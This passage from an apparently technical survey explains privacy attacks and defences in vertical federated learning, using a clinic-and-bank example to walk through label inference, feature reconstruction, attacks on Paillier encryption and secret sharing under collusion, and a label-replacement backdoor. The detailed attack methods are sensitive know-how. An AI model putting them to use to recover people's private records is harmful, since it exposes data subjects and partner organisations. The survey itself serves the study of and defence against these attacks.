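The two papers would lead to different predictions for a task like telling odd digits from even ones. Sorting the images into two groups probably wouldn't separate odd from even, so the attack would fail, as Liu and colleagues predict. But an attacker could sort the images into ten groups and try both labels for each. That takes 2^10 = 1,024 assignments, far fewer than Binary-LEA's full alternative for ten classes. Neither paper tests this. If it works, labels that cut across the natural groups would be less of an obstacle than task reassignment suggests, as long as each small group has mostly one label.

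Neither result changes the most serious risk for the clinic and the bank, which comes from the length and direction attacks of Li and colleagues. These attacks need only two classes and a readable gradient for each patient, so they work without clusters, labelled patients or a trained bottom model.

### Defences that change the labels

The clinic can also train on something other than the true labels, so that neither the gradients nor the bottom model reflects them directly. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021) introduced one such method, now often called label disguising. A small network, the confusional autoencoder, turns each label into a soft fake label that spreads probability over several classes, and a decoder turns the model's predictions back into real labels. The training objective favors fake labels that are as spread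 out and as different from the true ones as possible, while still requiring the decoder to recover the true labels.

In the three-class example, suppose the fake label for class 2 is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The gradient becomes (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) − (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) = (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), and a bank that reads the signs guesses class 3. The method was designed against attackers that see only batch averages and have no labelled records. The encoder's only input is the label, so everyone in the same class gets the same fake label, and the bank can still group patients by class. If it knows one patient in each class, it could work out the code, much as it could with the renumbering table.

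*KDk* (Arazzi, Nicolazzo and Nocera, 2024) makes the targets differ from record to record. The clinic first trains a teacher, a separate model whose predicted probabilities serve as labels for the joint model. Dividing the teacher's scores by a temperature τ before the softmax makes these probabilities more even. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at τ = 1, but 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 at τ = 4. The method then groups the k most probable classes so that the most likely one no longer stands out. It addresses all three attacks by Fu and colleagues, including those in which the attacker has a few labels. Arazzi and colleagues report that attack performance fell by more than 60% in the best cases, while the joint model's accuracy hardly changed. The method suits tasks with many classes, because with only two, grouping the top two would leave the joint model nothing to learn.

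*LADSG* (2025) combines three measures against the same attacks. It replaces the returned gradients with similar ones to prevent the attacker from reading labels from their signs, anonymises the labels through a teacher model to weaken what the bottom model learns, and looks for anomalies that would reveal a manipulated optimiser. The last measure is unusual because most defences assume that the attacker follows the protocol. It can only check what the clinic receives, since the optimiser runs on the bank's machines.

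| Defence | Attack it answers | What it presumes about the attacker | Effect on the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvell | Length and direction of gradients | Judges each gradient alone and knows no individual labels | Slower learning as noise increases |
| Moving the cut | Clustering and model completion | Works from the bottom model's embeddings | Accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.5 points |
| Renumbering table | Label enumeration | No labelled records, and classes of similar size | None |
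| Label disguising | Inference from batch gradients | Follows the protocol and does not know the code | Depends on how well the decoder recovers labels |
| *KDk* | Sign reading, model completion, manipulated optimiser | Has a small number of labelled records | Accuracy almost unchanged |
| *LADSG* | The same three | May manipulate its own training | Depends on how close the substitute gradients are |

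The most formal option is label differential privacy, in which the model is trained on labels with random errors, as with decision trees. With two classes and ε = 1, the clinic keeps each label with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73%, so nothing the bank receives can make it certain of David's label. *Label Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning* cites work showing that strong label privacy doesn't imply low attack accuracy. A model can learn the true pattern from a million noisy labels, and anyone with a good model can predict whether David will pay, even if he was never in the training set. The guarantee limits only what the clinic's record of David adds to that prediction. A single figure for attack accuracy doesn't separate this addition from what the model could predict without his record, so it helps to report results for training records and new records separately, as Fu and colleagues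 did.

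## What the active party can learn about other parties' features

The clinic sees more than the bank does. It can try to use David's embeddings and predictions to infer how much he spends each month.

A finished model and its predictions can be enough for the active party to infer other parties' features. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues assumed that cryptography hides every intermediate message, so the active party sees only the model and the predicted probabilities. They designed three attacks for different kinds of model.

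### Solving equations

Logistic regression adds up weighted features and passes the total through the sigmoid. Suppose David's features at the clinic contribute 1 to the total. The bank supplies one feature x, his spending on a scale from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2. The model gives him a probability of 0.881 of failing to pay. Taking the log-odds undoes the sigmoid and recovers the total:

ln(0.881 / 0.119) ≈ 2

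The bank's share of the total is 2 − 1 = 1. Since 2x = 1, x is 0.5.

One probability gives one equation, so with two classes the clinic can solve for one hidden feature. In a model with c classes, each class k has its own weights and total z_k, and the softmax turns the totals into probabilities v_k. The clinic can't recover the totals themselves, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. It can recover the differences:

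ln v_k − ln v_(k+1) = z_k − z_(k+1)

This gives c − 1 equations. If the bank has at most c − 1 features and its weights make the equations independent, the active party can recover the bank's feature values exactly.

In an example from the same paper, a bank wants to know a customer's deposit x and number of online purchases y, which another company holds. The model has three classes and predicts 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank subtracts the contributions of its own features, it has

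0.0003x + 0.01y = 2.434
−0.0002x + 0.03y = −1.511

The solution is x = 8,011.8 and y = 3.046. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the small errors come from rounding.

Luo and colleagues tested their attacks on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Hidden features solved exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit card | 30,000 | 23 | 2 | 1 |
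| Drive diagnosis | 58,509 | 48 | 11 | Up to 10 |
| News popularity | 39,797 | 59 | 5 | Up to 4 |

The error was zero whenever the number of hidden features was within the limit. A passive party that contributes only one or two features as a precaution can therefore make exact recovery easier.

When there are more unknown features than independent equations, infinitely many answers fit. If the bank has two features and the clinic knows only that 2x + y = 1, the attack picks the answer closest to zero, x = 0.4 and y = 0.2. Luo and colleagues scored these estimates by mean squared error (MSE), after scaling all features to between 0 and 1. The attack did much better than random guessing on the credit card and drive data.

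Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. A bound in the paper implies that the credit card features have an average squared value of about 0.07. Guessing zero for every feature would therefore give an error of about 0.07, at most about half the error of uniform random guessing, without using any predictions.

### Narrowing the paths in a decision tree

A single decision tree outputs only a class, so the attacker has no probabilities to turn into equations. If the attacker knows the tree, it can instead work out which path a record took. It follows the correct branch at each test on one of its own features and keeps both branches at each test on a hidden feature. It then discards every path that ends in a class other than the predicted one.

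In the paper's example, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and earns 2,000. These facts reduce the possible paths through the decision tree from five to two, and the predicted class leaves only one. That path includes a test on the customer's deposit, so the bank learns that the deposit is above 5,000. The attack gives ranges rather than exact values, and if several paths remain, the attacker picks one at random.

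Luo and colleagues used trees with up to five levels and counted how many of the hidden tests the attacker got right. The attack generally became less accurate as the number of hidden features grew. The drive diagnosis dataset was an exception because it has 11 classes, so only a few paths lead to each class.

### Training a generator

A logarithm cannot undo the hidden layers of a neural network, and a random forest allows too many combinations of paths. If 40 of 100 trees vote for a class, there are about 10^28 ways to choose those 40. For these models, the attacker trains a generator, a neural network that produces guesses at the hidden features:

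1. The clinic feeds a patient's known features and some random numbers into the generator, which outputs values for the bank's features.
2. It runs the joint model on its own features and these invented values.
3. It compares the result with the real prediction and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference.
4. It repeats this for all the predictions it has collected, then uses the generator to infer the same patients' features.

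In symbols, the clinic minimises

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ( f(a_i, G(a_i, r_i)), v_i ) + penalty

where G is the generator, f the joint model, a_i the clinic's features for patient i, r_i the random numbers and v_i the real prediction. The function ℓ measures the difference between the two predictions, and the penalty discourages guesses that vary too widely. Step 3 needs a model with gradients, which a random forest lacks, so the clinic first trains a neural network to imitate the forest.

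Luo and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see how much each contributed. They used logistic regression on the bank marketing data, with 40% of the features hidden.

| Version of the attack | MSE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.122 |
| Without the penalty | 0.147 |
| Without random numbers | 0.151 |
| Without known features as generator input | 0.171 |
| Without the generator | 0.286 |
| Random guess | 0.246 |

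The complete attack halves the error of random guessing, but part of this gain comes from not guessing at random. The expected error of a random guess that averages 0.5 is the error of always answering 0.5 plus the variance of the guess. The paper used two kinds of random guess, with variances of 0.083 and 0.063. Subtracting these from the error of random guessing gives an error of about 0.16 or 0.18 for always answering 0.5. The attack's error is between a quarter and a third lower than that.

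Accuracy also varied widely between features, which the average does not show. The attack was most accurate for hidden features that correlate with the attacker's own features or with the prediction. The clinic might therefore learn little about most of the bank's columns but a good deal about one. The attack also improved with more predictions, which the clinic can keep collecting as long as the model is in service.

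### Whether the clinic knows the bank's bottom model

All three attacks require knowing the weights or tests applied to the bank's features. In the first example, the clinic had to know that the weight was 2. Otherwise it would know only that the weight times x is 1, which also fits a weight of 4 and x = 0.25.

Luo and colleagues assume that the parties release the whole trained model to the active party, which has to check the model and explain its decisions. In their experiments, they trained each model centrally and gave it to the attacker. Usually, though, each party keeps its bottom model private. The same is true of tree systems, where each party holds part of every tree, as the survey by Liu and colleagues explains. Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022) add in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction* that a passive party may withhold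 its model as intellectual property.

The three attacks therefore apply when the parties agree to disclose the joint model, for instance so that a lender can explain why it refused a loan. They do not directly apply to the basic exchange between the clinic and the bank.

The clinic can learn something about the bank's features even if the bank's bottom model is private. Suppose the bank has only one feature, which contributes 1 to David's total and 2 to Farah's. If the model has no constant term, Farah's value is twice David's, whatever the weight. If the clinic also knows David's true value, it can calculate the weight and then every other patient's value.

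### Building a substitute model

Jiang and colleagues extend this idea to many features and to neural networks. Their first attack uses the real model. The clinic starts with a guess of zero for each of the bank's features, computes the prediction, and adjusts the guess until the prediction matches the real one. This attack works with a single prediction, while the generator needs more than 1,000 by their estimate. With 90% of the features hidden, the attack's error on the drive data and on satellite images was a third to a half of the error from equation solving.

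If the clinic doesn't have the bank's model, it first builds a substitute from auxiliary records, the records of people whose bank data it already knows. A few employees who are also the bank's customers might provide them. The clinic adjusts the substitute until the joint model gives the right predictions for these people, then runs the first attack on everyone else.

For logistic regression with d hidden features and c classes, the clinic must estimate c × d unknown weights. Each auxiliary record supplies c predicted values, so the clinic needs about d records. For a neural network with P parameters, it needs about P/c. In the experiments, a quarter as many records was enough to get errors close to those with the real model. This meant fewer than 10 people for logistic regression and fewer than 25 for neural networks.

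These networks had only eight neurons in each hidden layer. A bottom model with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs has about 12,400 parameters. For that model, the same estimate would be about 6,200 records, or 1,550 if a quarter of that were again enough. A simpler substitute model might need fewer records. Jiang and colleagues found that the attacker didn't have to know the exact structure of the bottom model, although logistic regression was a poor substitute for a neural network.

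They also tried auxiliary records with random feature values, which made the attack less accurate but still better than guessing. It isn't obvious how the clinic would obtain such records, because it can't choose the bank's half. It would have to open accounts at the bank under invented names, or get someone at the bank to help.

### How the shared index joins the evidence

The clinic requests each prediction by identifier, so it knows which of its own records the prediction belongs to. Equation solving depends on this link. The clinic found the bank's contribution by subtracting its own contribution for David, 1, from his total of 2. If it received 1,000 predictions in random order, it wouldn't know which contribution to subtract from which total. The generator also learns from matched pairs of known features and predictions.

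Jiang and colleagues used PyVertical to test their attack and found that private set intersection doesn't prevent it, because the clinic can still match each prediction to the right patient.

The index links predictions over time, just as it links training messages. A second prediction for David from the same model adds nothing if his features haven't changed, because it gives the same equation. But if the parties retrain the model, or build another from the same bank features, the new weights give a new equation. A clinic that knew the weights of both models could solve for twice as many features. Neither paper tests this, but it follows from the algebra. A limit based on the number of classes in one model may therefore understate how many features the clinic can recover.

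### Recovering binary features from embeddings

When the clinic can read the bank's embeddings, it can recover some of the bank's features without the bank's model or any auxiliary records. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN training in Vertical Federated Learning* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) studies networks in which the bank runs only its part of the first layer. The bank's embedding is then a weighted sum of its features, h = Wx, and the clinic applies all the later steps.

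If the clinic knows nothing about the bank's data, it provably can't recover the bank's features from the embeddings, even by sending false gradients. The bank could instead have had a rotated version of those features, with correspondingly rotated weights. Both versions would produce the same embeddings throughout training, so the clinic can't tell which is real.

Rotation usually turns zeros and ones into other numbers, however. If the clinic knows that a feature has only two values, such as married or not, it can look for a combination of embedding entries that is 0 or 1 for everyone. In this example the bank has two features and sends two numbers per patient:

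| Patient | Married | Spending | h_1 | h_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Farah | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Gita | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The clinic sees only the last two columns. It tries every pair of values for Ben and David except two zeros, and calculates what each pair implies for the others. If Ben is 1 and David is 0, the combination must be h_2 − h_1, which gives 1 for Farah and 0 for Gita. If Ben is 0 and David is 1, Gita would be 4/3. If both are 1, Farah would be 2. Only the first guess gives only zeros and ones, and it reproduces the column for marriage. The clinic still has to work out what the column means, but it may know the names of the bank's features, and a patient file that mentions a husband would help.

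With d hidden features, the search covers 2^d − 1 guesses, which is 32,767 for 15 features and about 10^15 for 50. The clinic can run the search on stored embeddings, so it has no time limit, and 15 features are few enough to search in full. Ye and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method for large d probably doesn't exist.

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on five datasets in which the passive party held 6 to 15 features. The attack recovered every binary feature with 100% accuracy, including the gender of 30,000 credit card holders and how 41,188 bank clients had been contacted. It also recovered a feature with several categories that the passive party had stored as four binary columns.

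The attack requires the bank's bottom model to be linear, so it fails if the bank applies an activation function before sending its embedding. The embedding must also have at least as many entries as the bank has features. The tests easily met this condition because the first layer had 60 to 200 or more units.

Ye and colleagues cut the network after the first layer, partly because this gives a passive party little opportunity to infer labels. Cutting there is the extreme case of moving the cut to protect the clinic's labels, and it completely exposes the bank's binary features.

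### Feature inference in 2025 and 2026

Most recent attacks on embeddings try to reconstruct images, and many work on bottom models with several layers. *VTarbel* (2025), a paper on forcing a model to make chosen predictions, describes the two basic methods. If the attacker has the bottom model, it adjusts a dummy input until its embedding matches the real one; otherwise, it trains an inverse network that turns embeddings back into inputs.

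Attacks that don't use the model's parameters need other information. According to *CausShield*, UnSplit must know the bottom model's structure but uses no auxiliary data. PCAT needs auxiliary data, which it uses with the top model to train a substitute without knowing the bottom model's structure. Such reconstructions are often worse when the bottom model is deep or the auxiliary data differ from the real data. *UIFV*, revised in January 2025, also works from embeddings, to avoid earlier attacks' dependence on particular model structures.

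In *URVFL* (2025), Yao, Li and colleagues drop the assumption that the active party follows the protocol. The attacker first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings the attacker can decode. It then uses the labels to help craft gradients that push the passive party's bottom model to imitate this encoder. The attack reconstructed data much better than earlier ones and evaded existing methods for detecting malicious behaviour. This doesn't contradict the proof by Ye and colleagues, which covers only attackers with no knowledge of the data, because a useful encoder has to be trained on similar data.

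The active party's features can also be a target. In *Stealing Data from Active Party in Vertical Split Learning*, Liu et al. (2025) reconstructed images from CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity faces with similarity scores of 0.51 and 0.59, where 1 means identical. Most details were still visible when the attacker's auxiliary data came from a different distribution. This substantially relaxes the need for matching auxiliary data, although the attack recovers the clinic's data rather than the bank's.

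Work on predictions has changed less. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tests a new defence against the generator and the attack by Jiang and colleagues, and still gives the active party the complete joint model. It extends the setting from two parties to as many as 25, with a trusted coordinator that combines the outputs.

An attacker therefore no longer needs the parameters of the bottom model, but it usually needs similar data, the model's structure or a way to manipulate training. Similar photographs are easy to find. A clinic would find it much harder to get records of other people's income and spending, so the image results probably overstate the danger to the bank.

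### Defences

| Defence | Attack it answers | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the bottom model private | Equation solving, path restriction, generator | Decisions are harder to explain, and a substitute model may get around it |
| Rounding probabilities to one decimal | Equation solving | Less precise predictions, and little effect on the generator |
| Releasing only the predicted class | Inversion with a real or substitute model | No probabilities |
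| *PRIVEE* | Generator and inversion | Needs a trusted coordinator and a limit on repeated requests |
| Noise on embeddings | Binary feature recovery | Accuracy falls as noise increases |
| Masquerade | Binary feature recovery | Almost no loss of accuracy, but an attacker can adapt |
| *CausShield* | Image reconstruction from embeddings | The passive party has to train an extra module |

The defences that change predictions work only if a party other than the clinic computes those predictions. In the basic exchange, the clinic runs the top model itself, so no one else can round the probabilities before the clinic sees them.

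Rounding works against equation solving because the logarithm magnifies small changes. If a coordinator rounds David's 0.881 to 0.9, the clinic's answer moves from 0.50 to 0.60. If it rounds 0.97 to 1.0, the log-odds are infinite and the clinic can't solve the equation. Rounding to three decimals changes little. The generator still works with coarse rounding because it learns from a pattern across many patients. Releasing only the class protects better and leaves the model's classification accuracy unchanged, but the clinic can't use the output to rank patients by risk.

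*PRIVEE* keeps the ranking of the classes but distorts the probabilities. In its simplest form, it multiplies each probability by 1 + σu, where σ sets the strength of the distortion and u is random. It draws larger values of u for more probable classes, so the order can't change. With σ = 1, probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 might become 0.22, 0.90 and 0.45. This takes 1.6 milliseconds for ten classes, compared with seven minutes for a version with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers. The results no longer add up to 1, so the clinic can't read them as chances of non-payment.

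Madabushi and colleagues prove that the protection weakens with repeated requests. In this example, u for the top class always lies between 2/3 and 1. If the clinic asks about David many times, the smallest value it receives for that class approaches 0.5 × 5/3 = 0.83, and dividing by 5/3 recovers the original 0.5. The coordinator has to either limit how often the clinic can ask about the same person or return the same answer each time.

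One defence reportedly produces errors up to 30 times those under its strongest competitor. A large error doesn't always mean strong protection, since an attacker can discard a bad reconstruction and guess. In the tests of inversion on handwritten digits, the error was mostly about 0.1 before any defence was applied. The images are largely black, and guessing black for every pixel would score about the same if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the attack was probably recovering little even then. The same caution applies to *OPUS-VFL* (2025), a system in which parties share only a small part of their updates. Its reported error rises from 6.85 with two parties to 79.64 with six, while other systems generally stay below 8.

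Differential privacy fits this problem poorly. Jiang and colleagues trained models with it and found that ε = 10 didn't stop the attack, while smaller values made the model less accurate. The guarantee covers people in the training set, but the attack targets people the clinic asks about later. Luo and colleagues point out that applying it to the predictions would require the model to give nearly the same answer for everyone.

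The masquerade defence, from Ye and colleagues, makes the binary search find an invented feature instead of a real one. The bank restricts its weights so that its real binary features no longer show up exactly in its embeddings, and adds an invented feature with random zeros and ones. In all five tests the attacker found only the invented feature. Ye and colleagues admit that an attacker could then keep the records where this feature is 0 and search again. The clinic may also be able to get around the defence by using the shared index to request David's embedding from the finished model twice. If the bank draws a new random value for each request, the two embeddings are either identical or differ by exactly the invented feature's weights, which the clinic can then subtract.

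*CausShield* tries to remove whatever the task doesn't need from the passive party's output. The passive party makes altered copies of each image that keep the main object but change details such as background and lighting. It then trains its module to produce the same output for all the copies, and sends only that output. The method needs no labels, unlike several earlier defences, and protects the data from the first training round. In tests on five datasets, it gave better privacy and accuracy than seven other defences. It depends on useful and private information being separate, as they often are in photographs. In the bank's data they overlap, because income helps predict unpaid bills and is also what the bank wants to hide.

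## Encryption, secret sharing and the assumption of no collusion

Most of the attacks so far work only if the attacker can read the parties' messages. The clinic and the bank can hide these messages with homomorphic encryption, which lets them compute on encrypted numbers, or with secret sharing, which splits each number into random-looking pieces. But encryption doesn't protect a message if its recipient colludes with whoever holds the key, and secret sharing fails if enough holders combine their pieces.

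### Adding encrypted numbers

Vertical systems usually use the Paillier scheme. Anyone can encrypt with its public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. In a toy version with the public number 15, a party encrypts m by picking a random number r and computing

c = (1 + 15m) × r^15

It keeps only the remainder after division by 225 (15 squared). With r = 2, the number 2 becomes 158, and with r = 4, the number 3 becomes 154. Someone who knows neither number can add them by multiplying the codes. The product is 158 × 154 = 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32.

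The key holder knows that 15 is 3 × 5 and can derive the decryption steps from that. It raises 32 to the fourth power and divides by 225, the square of 15, which leaves a remainder of 76. It then subtracts 1, divides by 15 to get 5, and multiplies by 4 to get 20. Dividing 20 by 15 leaves a remainder of 5, the sum of 2 and 3. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can feasibly factor.

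Raising a ciphertext to a known power multiplies the hidden number by that power, so the bank can multiply an encrypted value by one of its own features. The scheme can't multiply two encrypted numbers or compute a sigmoid. Because r is random, the same value gets a different ciphertext each time, and an observer can't tell whether two ciphertexts hide the same value. The observer can still see who sent them and which rows they are for.

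### Computing on shares

To share the number 37, the bank might keep 81 and give the clinic 56. The pieces add up to 137, and dropping the hundreds gives 37. The clinic can't work out the number from its piece alone, because any number from 0 to 99 is still possible. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own pieces.

Multiplication takes preparation. Suppose the parties hold shares of a = 6 and b = 7. They also hold shares of two random numbers, u = 4 and v = 5, and of their product, z = 20. They reveal a − u = 2 and b − v = 2, which say nothing about a and b as long as nobody knows u and v. Then

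ab = z + 2b + 2a − 2 × 2 = 20 + 14 + 12 − 4 = 42

and each party can compute its share of the result from its shares of z, a and b. Every multiplication uses up a fresh set of random numbers and requires an exchange of messages. A neural network needs millions of multiplications, which is why training on shares is slow.

### A coordinator that holds the key

Hardy and colleagues applied Paillier encryption to logistic regression, with a coordinator that holds the secret key. Since the scheme can't compute a sigmoid, they replaced the exact error term with an approximation. If y is 1 for a patient who fails to pay and −1 for one who pays, and s is the patient's total score, the error term becomes

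s/4 − y/2

The approximation is accurate when s is near zero. For a non-payer with a score of 4, the exact term is −0.018 but the approximation is 0.5, so training would lower a correct, confident score. In *Secure Bilevel Asynchronous Vertical Federated Learning with Backward Updating*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021) give this loss of accuracy and the slow arithmetic as the two main drawbacks of homomorphic encryption.

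Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Privacy Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, set out the steps:

1. The coordinator creates the keys and sends the public key to the clinic and the bank.
2. For every patient in the batch, the clinic encrypts its part of the error term, which includes the label, and sends it to the bank.
3. The bank encrypts its own part, a quarter of its score for the patient, and shares it with the clinic. Both can now add up the encrypted error terms.
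4. Each party multiplies the encrypted errors by its own features, adds up the results over the batch, and sends the encrypted gradient to the coordinator.
5. The coordinator decrypts the gradients and returns each one to its owner.

The clinic and the bank see each other's contributions only in encrypted form. The coordinator sees one total per feature and no individual patients.

### When the coordinator sides with the clinic

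If the coordinator shares its key with the clinic, the clinic can decrypt the bank's score for every patient. The coordinator also knows the bank's gradients. The scores and gradients together are enough for what Weng and colleagues call the reverse multiplication attack.

Suppose the bank has two features for David, x_1 and x_2, and a learning rate of 0.1. When the gradient is (1, 2), the bank's weights change by −0.1 and −0.2, and David's score falls by 0.7. After the next gradient, (3, 1), it falls by another 1.1. So

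x_1 + 2x_2 = 7
3x_1 + x_2 = 11

and the clinic finds x_1 = 3 and x_2 = 2. It needs as many independent equations as the bank has features, and it gets another one each time David's row comes up. The shared index tells it which scores are David's.

Weng and colleagues ran the attack on FATE, WeBank's open-source framework for federated learning. After 100 passes with batches smaller than 500, the attacker had enough independent equations to recover all of the passive party's data on two datasets. One had the payment records of 30,000 bank customers, with ten features to recover, and the other had 946 vehicle outlines, with nine. The attack failed on a dataset of breast cancer records with 20 features to recover. Weng and colleagues suspect it has too many features for so few records. Another possible reason is that several features, such as the radius, perimeter and area of the same cells,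 are nearly redundant, so the gradients provide few independent equations.

The attack may not require collusion, because the clinic could be running the coordinator itself and would then already have the key. Weng and colleagues point out that one of the participants usually sets up and maintains the coordinator for convenience. They also doubt that running it inside secure hardware would solve the problem, since researchers have broken such hardware with side-channel attacks.

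In some versions of the protocol, each party adds a random number to its encrypted gradient and subtracts it after decryption. This would hide the gradients from the attacker, but the clinic could still use the key to read the bank's score for every patient. *Privacy Threats Analysis to Secure Federated Learning* (2021) presents a stronger attack that uses quadratic equations as well as linear ones. With only the labels, its own part of the model and a very small amount of data, the attacker can recover up to all of the victim's training data.

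### Identifying digits in encrypted sums

SecureBoost, the tree system, needs no coordinator because the active party, here the clinic, holds the key. The bank sorts the patients into bins by a feature such as spending, adds up the clinic's encrypted gradients in each bin, and returns the sums. The clinic should learn only these sums.

A gradient takes up 64 bits, but the encryption works on 1,024, and the other 960 are normally zeros. In their reverse sum attack, Weng and colleagues mark the records in these unused bits. In decimal form, the clinic might send 0.250001 for Ben, 0.750010 for David, 0.250100 for Farah and 0.751000 for Gita. If the bank returns a sum of 0.500101 for its lowest spending bin, the clinic can tell that Ben and Farah are in it. The clinic learns the patients' order by spending, but not the amounts.

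When the parties trained a single tree, the attack recovered this order with 100% accuracy. A classifier trained on the leaked order was as accurate as one trained on the real data. Weng and colleagues treat the attacker as honest but curious because the extra digits don't disturb training. This is a loose use of the term, since an honest clinic would have sent zeros. The bank can't check what the clinic sent because it sees only encrypted numbers.

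### Inferring labels from batch gradients

Encryption can also hide each patient's gradient from the bank. But the bank has to update its bottom model, so it eventually receives a decrypted gradient for that model's parameters, averaged over the batch. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021) showed that this average is often unsafe to reveal, although many designers had assumed it was safe.

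Suppose a batch contains Ben and David, and the model has one output. The bank knows the inputs to the last layer of its own bottom model, (1, 2) for Ben and (3, 1) for David. The gradient for that layer is the sum of each patient's inputs multiplied by his error, e. If the total over the batch is (−1.6, −0.2), then

e_Ben + 3e_David = −1.6
2e_Ben + e_David = −0.2

so e_Ben is 0.2 and e_David is −0.6. The error is the predicted probability of not paying minus the label, so the negative value identifies David as the one who failed to pay. CAFE had to compare many overlapping batches to separate a total. The bank needs only one, because it already knows the multipliers.

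In general, the bank has one equation per input to the last layer and one unknown per patient. Liu, Zou and colleagues prove that it can recover every label if the batch is no larger than the number of independent equations. In larger batches many solutions fit, but the bank can rule out most of them because, with several classes, each patient's errors must add up to zero and only the true class can have a negative error. The bank guesses every patient's label and the other party's output, computes the gradient these guesses would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches the real one.

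| Batch size | Labels inferred, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Labels inferred, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 93.4% | 96.9% |
| 2,048 | 89.3% | 92.2% |

The attacker had no labelled records. For comparison, model completion with four labels per class reached 69.8% on CIFAR-10.

These tests used a fixed top model that adds the parties' outputs and applies a softmax. A trainable top model would make the labels harder to read, but for a small enough batch the bank could still separate the total into the same per-record gradients that an unencrypted system returns, because that step depends only on the bank's own last layer. With two classes, it could then compare the gradients' lengths and directions, as in the attacks by Li and colleagues. Liu, Zou and colleagues didn't test this combination, but the result follows from the algebra.

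Later work found that changes in the bottom model also reveal labels. *LEA* infers labels from the first such change. It also works from a total over many records and doesn't need small batches.

Standard defences worked poorly against the batch attack. With 2,048 photos per batch and no defence, the joint model was 81.5% accurate. Adding noise cut the attack's accuracy from 89.3% to 14.4%, but also cut the model's to 46.9%. Compressing the gradients reduced the model's accuracy to 18.2% and left the attack's at 87.4%. Label disguising worked much better, holding the attack to between 25% and 30% while the model stayed at about 80%. However, it hardly affected the model completion attack, which still inferred about 65% of the labels when the attacker knew 40 of them.

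### Changing a label without reading it

The bank can alter an encrypted gradient that it can't read, because Paillier allows addition on encrypted values, the same property that makes it useful. The patient who pays late is in class 2 and had the gradient (0.2, −0.5, 0.3). If the bank adds an encrypted 1 to the second entry and subtracts 1 from the third, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0.5, −0.7), which is what the clinic would have sent if the patient were in class 3. By doing this for records that carry a trigger, the bank can train its bottom model to link the trigger with class 3.

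This version of the label replacement attack requires the bank to infer the patient's label first. Liu, Zou and colleagues also found a simpler version that needs only one record known to belong to the target class. For each triggered record, the bank sends the known record's embedding, or random numbers, instead of the triggered record's own embedding. When the encrypted gradients come back, the bank updates its model using the known record's gradient, multiplied by an amplification factor, in place of the triggered record's gradient.

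In the tests, the attacker knew ten records of the target class and placed triggers on about 1% of the training images. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in some settings, while the model stayed accurate on ordinary inputs. A factor of 10 worked well, but much larger factors damaged the model. Encryption makes the attack harder to notice because the clinic can't examine the embeddings it receives.

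Label disguising can also block this attack, but only if the fake labels spread their probability over several classes. If each class just takes another class's label, the backdoor survives because the triggered records are relabelled in the same way as the rest. But more spreading makes the true labels slightly easier to infer, so the clinic has to balance protection against backdoors with protection against label inference.

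### A sum of three embeddings

Some systems hide each party's embedding by revealing only the sum. Suppose a pharmacy chain joins the clinic and the bank, and all three have a one-number embedding for David: 4 from the clinic, 5 from the bank and 2 from the pharmacy. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Party | Embedding | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
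| Bank | 5 | + 7 + 3 | 15 |
| Pharmacy | 2 | − 7 + 6 | 1 |
| Clinic | 4 | − 3 − 6 | −5 |

The masks cancel, and the total is 11. The clinic, which runs the top model, subtracts its own 4 and learns that the bank and the pharmacy together contributed 7. If the pharmacy tells the clinic that it contributed 2, the clinic can work out that the bank's embedding is 5.

Better cryptography would not prevent this, because the clinic is supposed to receive the sum and can subtract the known contributions from it. If the pharmacy left the project, the clinic could do this alone, so a secure sum gives no protection when the clinic has only one partner.

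Tran, Castiglia and colleagues use masks of this kind in *PBM-VFL* and state that they assume no collusion. Zhang and colleagues do consider collusion, and distinguish honest-but-curious parties, which work alone, from "honest-but-colluding" parties, which follow the protocol but share their records of it. In their system, the parties add up the masked scores by one route and the masks by another. They accept that colluding parties may be able to remove a mask and read the bank's score for David, but argue that his features stay safe because infinitely many combinations of weights and features give the same score.

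That argument applies only to a single equation. The reverse multiplication attack works because a series of scores, together with the changes in the weights, can leave only one solution. The score is also sensitive in itself, since it is the bank's contribution to predicting whether David will pay.

Zhang and colleagues make the same argument about labels, but for labels it fails even without collusion. Their system sends every party the error term for each record. With the logistic loss used in their experiments, this term is negative for one class and positive for the other, so a passive party can sort the records by label from the sign alone.

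### Three servers, of which one may be corrupt

The parties can also hand the computation to outside servers. The 2026 protocols by Jin and colleagues use three, and split each number into three pieces that add up to it. To share 37, the bank might use 58, 91 and 88, which add up to 237, and again the hundreds drop out. Each server gets two of the pieces:

| Server | Pieces it holds | Piece it lacks |
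|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58, 91 | 88 |
| 2 | 91, 88 | 58 |
| 3 | 88, 58 | 91 |

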